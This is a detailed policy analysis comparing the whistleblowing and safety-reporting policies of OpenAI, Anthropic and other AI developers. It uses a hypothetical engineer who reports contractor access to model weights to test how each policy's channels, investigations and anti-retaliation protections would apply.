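The policy doesn't make clear whether "honest" applies only to feedback or also to performance management. If it applies to both, a performance plan that a manager starts because of an employee's report is still retaliation. Otherwise, the manager could defend any plan by calling it performance management. The first reading makes more sense, since OpenAI's own examples of retaliation include demotion and reduced responsibilities, which companies often present as performance management. Even so, OpenAI doesn't specify who judges whether a manager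 was honest, or what happens when a report was only one of several reasons for a punishment, which is the situation California's contributing-factor test covers.

OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI safety concern needs more attention. A report is in bad faith if the sender knows it is false or misleading. Someone who sincerely believes a rumour on thin evidence does not fit clearly into either category. The 2024 text expressly protected concerns that later proved unsubstantiated. The new text omits that sentence, although its definition of good faith still protects a reasonable mistake.

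Because good faith now depends on a belief about misconduct or AI safety, the promise not to retaliate may not cover reports of a security weakness that involves neither. For example, an employee could have noticed that the forum the hacker entered in 2023 was poorly protected before the breach, without suspecting anyone of breaking a rule or thinking that a model would hurt someone. OpenAI does encourage staff to report when they are unsure whether something counts as misconduct, and an employee could reasonably rely on that. She would be safer if OpenAI stated plainly that the policy covers weak security.

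The promise not to retaliate covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. Former employees appear only in the appendix for the European Union. In the survey, too, OpenAI named only current employees and contractors as people its policy protects.

OpenAI asks contractors to report possible misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A contractor who found that his login gave him access to model weights might tell a staffing agency before he told OpenAI. That would delay OpenAI's response and tell more people about an unfixed flaw. He could argue that exposed weights are an emergency, but he would have to make that judgment himself.

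### The Integrity Line and outside authorities

The Compliance team manages the Integrity Line, which takes spoken and written reports. Staff can exchange messages with the team through the line while remaining anonymous, so an investigator can ask for missing details, which is usually difficult with anonymous reports. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. This can be a problem for someone who, to avoid being identified, leaves out details that only a few people know.

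Staff may report to outside authorities, including regulators, law enforcement and Congress, at any time without telling OpenAI beforehand. OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. It gives the California Attorney General's hotline as an example, and mentions reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues and of breaches of SB 53. The policy departs from the consent requirement that whistleblowers described to the SEC in 2024.

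Journalists and independent researchers do not count as authorities under the policy. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. Only the EU appendix describes when the law may protect a public disclosure. OpenAI said in its announcement that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. It cited the technology's implications for national security as the reason.

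OpenAI described broader protection than this in its response to a Future of Life Institute survey. The survey asked whether companies protect disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", the broadest option, and added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The note matches the policy's text, but "Full" would lead an employee to expect protection for talking to a reporter as well.

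### Misconduct gets an investigation

OpenAI defines misconduct as conduct that violates a law, a regulation or company policy, or that endangers health and safety in the workplace. Staff can report it to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the Integrity Line or the company's security investigators. The company then handles the report in steps:

1. It aims to acknowledge the report within 2 business days.
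2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security.
3. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
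5. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the reporter receives an update no later than 30 days after the report.
6. For certain concerns, among them retaliation, discrimination and harassment, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether she needs support or has suffered retaliation.

The 30-day deadline is for an update, so OpenAI can meet it by telling the person who raised the concern that the investigation is still going on. The later check is optional, and the examples of cases that get one don't include security reports.

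The check also comes early. PPG fired Lawson some months after his complaints, and OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner the year after he wrote his security memo. A manager who wants to avoid suspicion has reason to wait for the next round of reviews. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) uses a stricter benchmark, which requires a company to actively watch for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation ends. Every policy it rated in November 2025 scored zero on this point. OpenAI introduced its check two months later, but the check would still fall well short of the benchmark.

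### AI safety concerns get a review

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith concern that its products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include harmful outputs, gaps in pre-launch testing, weak monitoring and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for managing severe risks. The company prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary work discussions, but they can escalate them to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

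Compliance then consults people with relevant expertise. Together they check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, and whether those people have enough information. If so, Compliance may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that involved the appropriate people, and end the review. Otherwise it can take the matter to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. The policy sets no deadline for an acknowledgement, an update or an answer, although Compliance promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended.

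OpenAI has a reasonable argument for treating these reports differently. Researchers often disagree about how much testing a model needs, and an investigator looking for a broken rule is poorly equipped to settle the question. Treating each disagreement as an accusation could also make colleagues less willing to argue openly. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated, and tells them that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

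The separation began in the 2024 policy, under which OpenAI referred concerns about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. An employee's objection to a launch could therefore go to the people planning it. Since January 2026, Compliance has acted as an intermediary and can take concerns as far as the board. But it checks how a decision was made and doesn't promise to judge whether the decision was sound. If executives know about a danger and accept it, the review can end without anyone reconsidering it.

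OpenAI's definition of misconduct includes violations of AI safety law and intentional violations of the company's own AI safety policies. OpenAI should therefore investigate a deliberate breach of the Preparedness Framework, while an accidental one belongs in the review. The person reporting a breach usually can't tell at first whether it was deliberate. Finding out would take interviews and documents, which OpenAI promises only for misconduct.

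### Where a report of weak security belongs

The misconduct category has a heading called "Security", which looks like the natural place for the engineer's report. But OpenAI's examples are mostly things that staff do to the company:

- gaining improper access to systems;
- bypassing access controls;
- setting up or using unauthorised communication channels;
- mishandling restricted data;
- taking internal information out of the company.

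The 2024 examples, which were misuse of systems, leaks and misappropriated data, also treated employees as the threat and the company as the victim. A company needs such rules, but they can be used against people who raise concerns. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, one of them said the company had objected to his contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns", as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports.

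If the engineer in the test case worked at OpenAI, she would have to identify something a person did wrong to report misconduct. The contractors may have done nothing wrong, since the company gave them credentials that allow too much access, and perhaps none of them has looked at the weights. Her manager is more likely to have committed misconduct if a security policy required him to fix the flaw or pass it on. She could go straight to Compliance and should hear back within 2 business days.

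The case might then go to the Security team, where both she and her manager work. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest first, and a careful check would send the case to another team. The investigators would look into whether the manager broke a rule. If OpenAI has no rule about how quickly staff must repair such a flaw, they could correctly clear him while the weights remain exposed. OpenAI says it also considers improvements to its policies and processes after an investigation, so the case might still lead to a repair.

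OpenAI could also use its "Security" examples against her if she tested the credentials or copied the account list to a private device. It has dropped its 2024 request that staff not investigate on their own, but she still has good reason to let Compliance gather the evidence.

An employee who finds a security flaw that could let someone steal a model can report it as an AI safety concern without identifying a culprit. OpenAI commits in its safety framework to protect against this kind of theft, so she can report the flaw as noncompliance with the framework. She can add that a thief could run the stolen model without any of OpenAI's safeguards, so the flaw puts third parties at risk as well as the company.

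The next step depends on who knew about the problem. If her manager kept it from his superiors, the right people have not yet made a decision, and Compliance should take the problem to them. That could get the flaw fixed faster than an inquiry into the manager's conduct would. But if the head of security knows about the credentials and has decided to wait for the company's move to a new storage system in six months, Compliance may find that an informed person with the proper authority has made the decision. The engineer would have no deadline to invoke while she waits and no way to appeal afterwards.

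She would probably do best to report both the manager's possibly deliberate inaction and the breach of the framework. Nothing in the policy prevents this, and the ban on retaliation covers both kinds of report. She would be relying on OpenAI to recognise that the same facts need both an investigation and a safety review.

### AIWI's assessment

AIWI first examined the 2024 policy and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership. It compared the text with Transparency International's principles and the EU Whistleblower Directive, and used the Future of Life Institute's data to check it against what OpenAI said about its practice. Outside experts contributed to the analysis and reviewed it. They included Wim Vandekerckhove, who leads the group behind the ISO guideline on whistleblowing; Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer; and Ashley Gjøvik, a former Apple employee who, according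 to AIWI, suffered retaliation for reporting internally.

In a preliminary comparison published on 27 January 2026, two weeks after the new version appeared, AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the findings, so the overlap doesn't show that AIWI caused the changes.

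The three critical improvements were the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the deadlines. AIWI itself considers the first two partial solutions. For example, it notes that OpenAI doesn't specify whether the experts who review safety concerns are internal or external. AIWI praises the deadlines, but OpenAI states them only for misconduct. The separate safety category also has a drawback, because OpenAI uses it to invite such concerns while telling staff not to expect an investigation.

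AIWI called the result the most comprehensive policy of any frontier AI company, and The Information ran its report under a headline saying that OpenAI had one-upped Anthropic. With so few published policies to compare, this is a modest distinction. AIWI found several gaps:

- **Independence.** OpenAI gives no details that would show how far Compliance is independent of Legal, HR and the executives.
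- **Appeals.** A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no described way to appeal or to take her case directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee.
- **Identity.** OpenAI promises to obtain a reporter's consent before sharing her identity more widely only in the EU appendix, so staff elsewhere don't know whether they have the same protection.
- **Results.** OpenAI doesn't commit to reporting regularly on the system's performance to the board, the staff or the public.
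- **Legal force.** The text doesn't establish that staff could enforce the promise beyond what statutes already give them. Nor does OpenAI rule out using attorney-client privilege to keep discussions of a report secret in a later retaliation case.

OpenAI's policy also omits several duties under California law, including monthly updates to the whistleblower during an investigation, though AIWI accepts that the company may perform them anyway. The policy lacks appeals and guarantees of independence, which are fairly basic items on AIWI's general list of what a whistleblowing policy should contain. AIWI expects that well-informed insiders may avoid the channel while these gaps remain, particularly if their report concerns senior leaders or a catastrophic risk.

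### Practice beyond the text

In its survey answers, OpenAI claimed more independence for its whistleblowing function than either version of the policy describes. It said the function could start investigations on its own, even into senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. It also said staff can report to board members and board committees. Neither version of the policy lists the board as a channel, and Aschenbrenner says HR gave him a formal warning for sending his memo to the board. If OpenAI now welcomes reports to directors, it could easily tell its staff. The survey answers are self-reported, though OpenAI's admission that it had no deadlines makes the others somewhat more believable. An employee also can't invoke survey answers as easily as she could a policy.

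Press reports since the Hugging Face attack give a less favourable picture. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that concerns about security at OpenAI began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Employees told top executives and the board that foreign governments and other outsiders could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Reuters also reports that OpenAI has begun to change its approach to security. Karl Koch, who co-leads AIWI, now openly distrusts the company. After the autumn dismissals, Koch and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's actions "keep contradicting its words".

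The most useful case for judging the safety review is a warning that two employees emailed to top executives months before the attack. They wrote that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests meant to measure their abilities and secure them. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report republished by Business Standard.

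The two employees raised their AI safety concerns through normal channels first, as OpenAI asks. If they had then escalated to Compliance, it would have reviewed whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The executives had the authority to decide and had seen the emails. Compliance could have pressed for a second review by the board's committee, but it could also have closed the matter as a business decision. The report doesn't mention any punishment of the two employees, so OpenAI may have kept its promise not to retaliate even though their warning had no effect.

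## Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has published a policy for staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In November 2025 the company had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), although it had described one in its survey answers. The first public version is dated 4 December 2025. Anthropic gave its staff a revised version in February 2026 but, according to its log of RSP updates, did not post it publicly until 24 March.

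The revision accompanied a complete rewrite of the RSP. Because the reporting policy covers only breaches of the RSP, Anthropic changes what staff can report under the policy whenever it changes its commitments in the RSP. The rewritten RSP contains few firm commitments about security, and a flaw that exposes a model's weights may not breach any of them.

### Who receives a report, and what follows

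Under the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) named Jared Kaplan as the officer at the time. Reports about the officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president. Staff could report anonymously through a system supplied by Navex.

Since February, employees have been able to ask for another senior leader to receive their report instead of the officer, who remains the default recipient. The outside hotline is still available. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires that at least one available recipient be an executive who does not report to the officer, and that any report about the officer reach at least one board member.

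Who receives a report matters because the officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models, and interprets the RSP. If a report concerned a security risk he had already accepted, he would be reviewing his own decision. Another executive could review the report more freely, but might still have to ask the officer whether the RSP forbids accepting the risk.

The February revision also lets staff ask informally whether something might breach the RSP. These conversations suit someone who is unsure how to read a long and often vague document, but they do not count as reports, and Anthropic's duty to investigate begins only when it receives a report. An employee who has raised a problem informally is therefore safer if she also files a dated report. Otherwise, if her manager later punishes her, the company could deny that she reported the problem.

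Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any substantiated problems and document its findings. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic notifies the board promptly and may also inform the public.

The RSP sets no deadlines, unlike OpenAI's rules for misconduct reports. But Anthropic promises to investigate every report of a breach, whereas OpenAI reviews many comparable concerns rather than investigating them. The quarterly updates make it harder for one executive to suppress a report.

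### Retaliation and outside reports

Anthropic's policy bans retaliation and lists examples of it. It also allows staff to report "potential violations of law" to authorities. This permission covers less than the internal reporting process, because a breach of the RSP may break no law. If an employee thinks Anthropic has ignored her report of such a breach, the policy may give her nowhere else to take it.

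Anthropic has blacked out parts of the published policy, which makes it harder for outsiders to assess. The policy also allows requests for "exceptions". These could help an employee, for example by letting her report to a different recipient, but exempting a manager from the ban on retaliation would defeat the policy's purpose.

Former employees have more freedom to criticise the company in public. Anthropic promises in the RSP not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff, job candidates or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about it. If it uses a non-disparagement clause, the clause must not stop anyone from revealing that it exists. OpenAI's old exit documents forbade people from revealing this. Anthropic's promise refers to "safety concerns" and does not release anyone from a duty to keep secrets. After leaving, the engineer could say she thought the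 model was unsafe because someone could steal it, but she could not explain how it could be stolen.

### What counted as a breach in 2025

When the first reporting policy appeared, version 2.2 of the RSP committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. For its most capable models, this meant AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these protections are meant to make the models harder to misuse and to prevent theft of their weights.

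If a model required ASL-3 protection and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* obliged the company to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. An employee who found a serious gap between a model's actual security and the ASL-3 standard could therefore cite this obligation.

In May 2025 Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer had to defend against "sophisticated insiders" or insiders working under pressure from a state. It argued that the harm it feared most, help with weapons, would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that they would be more likely to get it by bypassing the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing a model. Under this change, a report about what a skilled and dishonest employee could take might not describe a breach.

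Anthropic can change its RSP so that conduct that once breached the policy no longer does. In October 2024 it disclosed four instances in which it had not fully followed the first RSP. In one, it finished a round of model tests three days late. In another, tests lacked a safety margin that the RSP required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case and dealt with some of the problems partly by changing the RSP, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. None of the four instances concerned security, but Anthropic could loosen a security requirement in the same way, and an employee who later noticed the same conduct would have no breach to report.

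### What counts as a breach since RSP 3.0

The first RSP committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others with weaker protections continued. It now separates its own plans from the standard it thinks the whole industry should meet, and makes no unconditional promise to meet that standard by itself.

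Most of the policy's demanding security language is in its recommendations for the industry, and falling short of these is not in itself a breach. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's level SL4, where even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to do catastrophic harm by stealing weights. It also recommends controls strong enough to restrain employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

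Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains three kinds of statement about the company's own security:

- **Existing protections.** For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, which include security controls.
- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a report describing its safeguards and how well they work. It must then keep its practice in line with the description, or track and report noteworthy deviations.
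- **The Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This is a separate list of goals, including security goals, which Anthropic grades in public. It calls them "not hard commitments".

The first is the most useful to a whistleblower because it sets a minimum standard. But it appears in a column that, according to a footnote, only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Anthropic repeats the promise in the Roadmap, where it says its protections will be at least as rigorous as today's but that it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". A successful theft would therefore not prove that Anthropic had broken this promise.

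The rule on Risk Reports lets Anthropic either keep a control it has described or drop it and report the change. An employee who notices the change may have to wait months to learn whether Anthropic will disclose it. Anthropic must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but the company itself judges whether they do.

The following table applies version 3.4 to some common failures:

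| Security failure | Breach of the RSP? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic lets ASL-3 protections become weaker than before | Probably, though Anthropic judges what is equally strong |
| Anthropic drops an important control described in a Risk Report and never reports it | Yes |
| Anthropic drops the same control and discloses this in the next Risk Report | Probably not |
| Anthropic misses a security goal in the Roadmap and reports the failure | No |
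| Anthropic misses the goal and hides the failure | Yes, because Risk Reports must cover missed goals |
| Security falls short of the industry recommendations | No, unless a special commitment about competitors applies |
| An intruder reads an internal staff forum, as happened at OpenAI in 2023 | Probably not, unless the intruder exploited a lapse in a promised control |

The special commitments apply in a few situations, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research. Anthropic must then delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That argument would have to account for theft of the model's weights, so poor protection of them could become a breach.

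The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the new RSP contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. His criticism applies less to security, because an employee can check whether a control described in a Risk Report is in place and whether it has been changed without disclosure. But he is right about how much Anthropic judges for itself, including whether its protections are still as strong as before.

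For example, the Roadmap describes Anthropic's plan in February 2026 to explore a small research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical security controls. Anthropic first set a deadline of 15 May to list the necessary components and analyse costs, then moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project, although it had not focused on the physical controls.

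An employee might reasonably think the project was incomplete without what was omitted, but she would have little to report as a breach, because Anthropic had disclosed both the delay and the omission. This openness is useful because outsiders can see the gap and criticise it. The remaining security goal is even harder to hold the company to. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key improvements by July 2027, so it could leave out any particular one and still meet the goal.

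### The engineer's report at Anthropic

If the engineer in the test case worked at Anthropic, she could have argued in December 2025 that the unreleased model required ASL-3 security and didn't have it. Her best example would have been an ordinary outside thief who tricks a contractor into giving up a password, because the exclusion of insiders would cover a dishonest contractor.

Under version 3.4, she has to identify a promise that the contractors' access breaks. If the company gave them their logins in the spring, she can say that protection of the weights has weakened. If they have had access for years, she cannot show a decline, even though the danger is the same.

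She may have a stronger case if she compares the access with Anthropic's descriptions of its security. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan under which staff would get only temporary access to weights, with the fewest permissions necessary. Each request would need a justification and an employee's approval. Standing access for 40 contractor accounts would contradict that plan. Anthropic called the plan non-binding, but its first Risk Report under the new RSP, published in February 2026, has a section on notable security controls. If that section describes similar limits and they don't exist, the Risk Report is inaccurate, and she has a good argument that Anthropic has breached the RSP.

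An employee may not be able to read the full Risk Report. RSP 3.0 gave all staff with regular clearance the unredacted reports. Since July, Anthropic has only had to share them with at least 200 employees, and the others receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company, which is a sensible security reason. But fewer employees can now compare the full report with the systems they work on.

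Another difficulty is that a model still in training may not appear in any Risk Report. A report has to cover an unreleased model only if Anthropic uses it internally and has determined that it poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in an earlier report. Without such coverage, the engineer would have to rely on controls that Anthropic describes for its systems in general, or show that the model is capable enough to need ASL-3 protection.

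As at OpenAI, investigators could clear her manager without getting the credentials fixed, because the RSP sets no deadline for repairing a known flaw.

Even so, she has good reason to use the process. Staff may report "potential noncompliance", so she doesn't have to prove a breach first. She should name the ASL-3 promise and the relevant Risk Report rather than write only that contractors have too much access. If she leaves out the link to the RSP, someone could argue that her report, and any protection for it, fell under another policy. She could also send the same facts through Anthropic's general compliance channel.

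The December policy is less clear about whether it covers contractors. Anthropic wrote it "specifically" for employees and board members. AIWI thought it also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that test models, but wanted Anthropic to clarify how far it covered them and the rest of its extended workforce.

Either of them could report anonymously through the outside hotline, but Anthropic is also building a system that could help identify a reporter. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders". The system could detect the theft that the engineer fears, but it might also flag her when she opens the list of contractor accounts to check her facts.

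### Does the law protect a report about the RSP?

The policy defines protected activity as action "protected by law", yet its examples include internal reports of RSP breaches. AIWI noted this difficulty in December 2025. It said the statement could rest on various legal bases and that it wanted Anthropic to clarify them.

Anthropic calls its RSP voluntary, and no general law protects an employee merely for reporting a breach of a voluntary company policy. California's section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of law. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, protects reports that a developer has violated the act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes. It also protects disclosures of specific and substantial dangers to the public. An RSP breach could involve a legal violation or such a danger, but the law would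 then protect the employee for reporting the violation or danger, not the breach of the RSP.

Anthropic has reduced this overlap by keeping its legal duties in a separate document. According to its Transparency Hub, a public overview of its safety practices, the Frontier Compliance Framework is Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 and covers how it protects model weights. The RSP remains a voluntary statement of what Anthropic considers best practice. If the contractors' access violates only the compliance framework, the engineer may have a stronger legal claim but no RSP breach to report. She can use the published reporting policy if the access violates only the RSP, but she may not have statutory protection.

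Someone who reports an RSP breach that no statute covers has to rely on Anthropic's own promise not to retaliate. A lawyer for the company could argue that "protected by law" limits the whole definition, so that an RSP report counts only if a statute already protects it. The clause would then add no protection. The reporter's lawyer could answer that Anthropic had no reason to list RSP reports unless it meant to protect them all. The RSP supports the reporter's reading, because it promises to "protect reporters from retaliation" without any legal condition, but that doesn't settle whether the reporter could enforce the promise.

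The wording could lead an employee to believe that the law protects her report when only company policy does. She might then report without consulting a lawyer, and discover the mistake only after losing her job. Anthropic could prevent this by promising to protect every good-faith report about the RSP and stating separately which reports the law also protects.

### Promised monitoring, and no regular figures

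In its first assessment, published on 18 December 2025, AIWI viewed the policy favourably but called it partial because it leaves out other misconduct and violations of law. AIWI also noted that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. Anthropic was under some milder pressure, however, because AIWI had been campaigning for publication since July.

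AIWI most strongly praised Anthropic's promise to check compliance with the policy through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". No other frontier AI company had publicly committed to monitoring its internal whistleblowing system. AIWI acknowledged that it did not know what Anthropic would measure or how. It suggested tracking the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the number of retaliation cases, and asking whistleblowers how satisfied they were with the process. AIWI wrote that if Anthropic also published the results, it would be the first AI company to do so.

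Anthropic had earlier informally shared some information about use of the system during a review of the RSP with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company is not known to have published regular figures since. The Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, describes three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and the anonymous channel for RSP breaches. It gives no numbers for these channels.

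Anthropic's broader Safety and Compliance Reporting policy is not known to be public either, and AIWI found it confusing how the RSP policy relates to the company's other internal policies. The broader policy matters a great deal for security because someone who found an exposed system that didn't violate the RSP would most likely report it there. Outsiders cannot tell whether the policy covers such reports or whether it protects the people who make them as well as the RSP policy does.

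The Future of Life Institute knew of no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic between its summer 2025 assessment and November of that year. This is mildly reassuring, but punished employees often stay silent, and the period ended before the policy was public. The RSP requires a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The reviewer could discover that the board never received a quarterly update. But the review covers procedure rather than outcomes, so it could miss a manager who quietly moved an employee off an important project after she reported him.

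## What publishing a policy changes, and the companies that have not done it

Of the six AI companies that AIWI was rating in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published its policy on RSP breaches that December. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published nothing comparable by June 2026, although each claims to have a policy.

An unpublished policy could protect staff just as well as a published one. Publishing it lets people check it, compare it with other companies' policies and quote it back to the company, but whether a worker can sue to enforce it depends on contract law.

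### The Publish Your Policies campaign

AIWI launched its campaign, Publish Your Policies, at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington in July 2025. More than 35 organisations and scholars signed its open call, *AI Companies*, which sets out two levels of transparency, with the first as the minimum.

To meet Level 1, a company publishes its policy and most of the documents the policy relies on, such as a safety framework. The policy should cover who may report and what, deadlines, appeals, the investigators' independence and the routes to outside authorities. AIWI also wants the policy to state clearly that it creates rights that individuals can enforce, and who has those rights.

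To reach Level 2, a company must publish evidence of how its system works in practice. AIWI's examples include the figures it later suggested to Anthropic, such as the number of retaliation cases and the share of whistleblowers who left after reporting. A company could reach Level 2 even with bad figures, because AIWI rates only openness.

AIWI applied Level 1 generously. It marked OpenAI as meeting the standard even though the company's public policy at the time was still the three-page 2024 text, which lacked several of these items. No company in the table met Level 2.

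One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that his organisation had offered the company support before and after the launch. AIWI had also asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. Koch declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The letter is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company objected to the campaign's request or to AIWI approaching its staff. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish their policies. Neither replied, but that doesn't suggest that either of them sent the letter.

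### Where the other companies stand

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July with evidence up to 3 June, compares nine AI companies. The institute's survey included 16 questions on whistleblowing, such as who receives reports, whether investigators need management's approval, which forms of retaliation the company forbids, and whether its employment or exit agreements could deter disclosure. Five companies replied. The institute found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy.

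**Google DeepMind** relies on Google's code of conduct, which describes reporting channels and bans retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of late 2025, Google called this code its public whistleblowing policy and said that several internal policies also cover the subject. The institute disagreed and recorded that Google DeepMind had no public policy. Yet the institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress, according to Fortune (2025). These judgments are compatible because Google had revealed a good deal about its policy in the survey without releasing the text. Google reported no changes in 2026.

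In its survey answers, Google claimed to protect disclosures to outsiders when internal channels fail, and the survey counted accredited journalists as outsiders. Google also said that some of its agreements contain clauses limiting public disclosure. An employee who wanted to speak to a reporter would need to know whether the protection overrides those clauses, and a job applicant can't read the internal policies to find out.

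**Meta** did not answer the 2025 survey but answered in 2026, saying that it has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, available to all its personnel and summarised in its public code of conduct. The survey included a question about why companies with private policies keep them private, and Meta described its policy without giving a reason. It is also developing a procedure for reporting specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk and breaches of its safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

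At Meta, the engineer in the test case could use the new procedure if the framework promised the security that the contractors' access undermines. But her report would go to the Chief AI Officer even if he had accepted the risk himself, and Meta has not said whether it would go to someone else in that case.

**xAI** answered the 2025 survey but not the 2026 one. It said it had a non-public policy and gave no reason for keeping it private. Of the concerns on the institute's list, the policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations. It named no specific forms of retaliation, set no deadlines, and protected outside disclosures only if they went to a competent regulator. The company has separately said staff can raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. The engineer's discovery might not qualify as a legal violation or an imminent threat, because weak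 access controls may be legal and theft of the weights may not be imminent. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so a different policy may apply now.

**Mistral**, the French developer, says it has a "formalized whistleblower policy" and an anonymous channel for users to report problems or suspected fraud. The Future of Life Institute found no public copy of the policy, and Mistral did not answer the survey. An employee would have to check internally whether staff can use the channel and whether the policy covers security.

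The index also covers three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and reports no public policy at any of them. Alibaba's code of ethics does mention whistleblower rules and a ban on retaliation.

### What the index can and cannot measure

The Future of Life Institute rated each company's policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 features, which it grouped into five areas. It gave no points where it had no information.

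| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

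Google has not published a policy comparable to OpenAI's, but it scores slightly higher because the institute also gives credit for survey answers. For example, Google received 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosures to the media, while OpenAI received 5. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company can therefore score well by describing its private policy favourably, whereas publishing the policy would let critics find its gaps.

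Publication also lets readers check the index's scores. OpenAI's 0 for anonymous two-way communication looks like a mistake, because its Integrity Line offers this under the January 2026 policy. Nobody outside Google or Meta can check those companies' scores in the same way.

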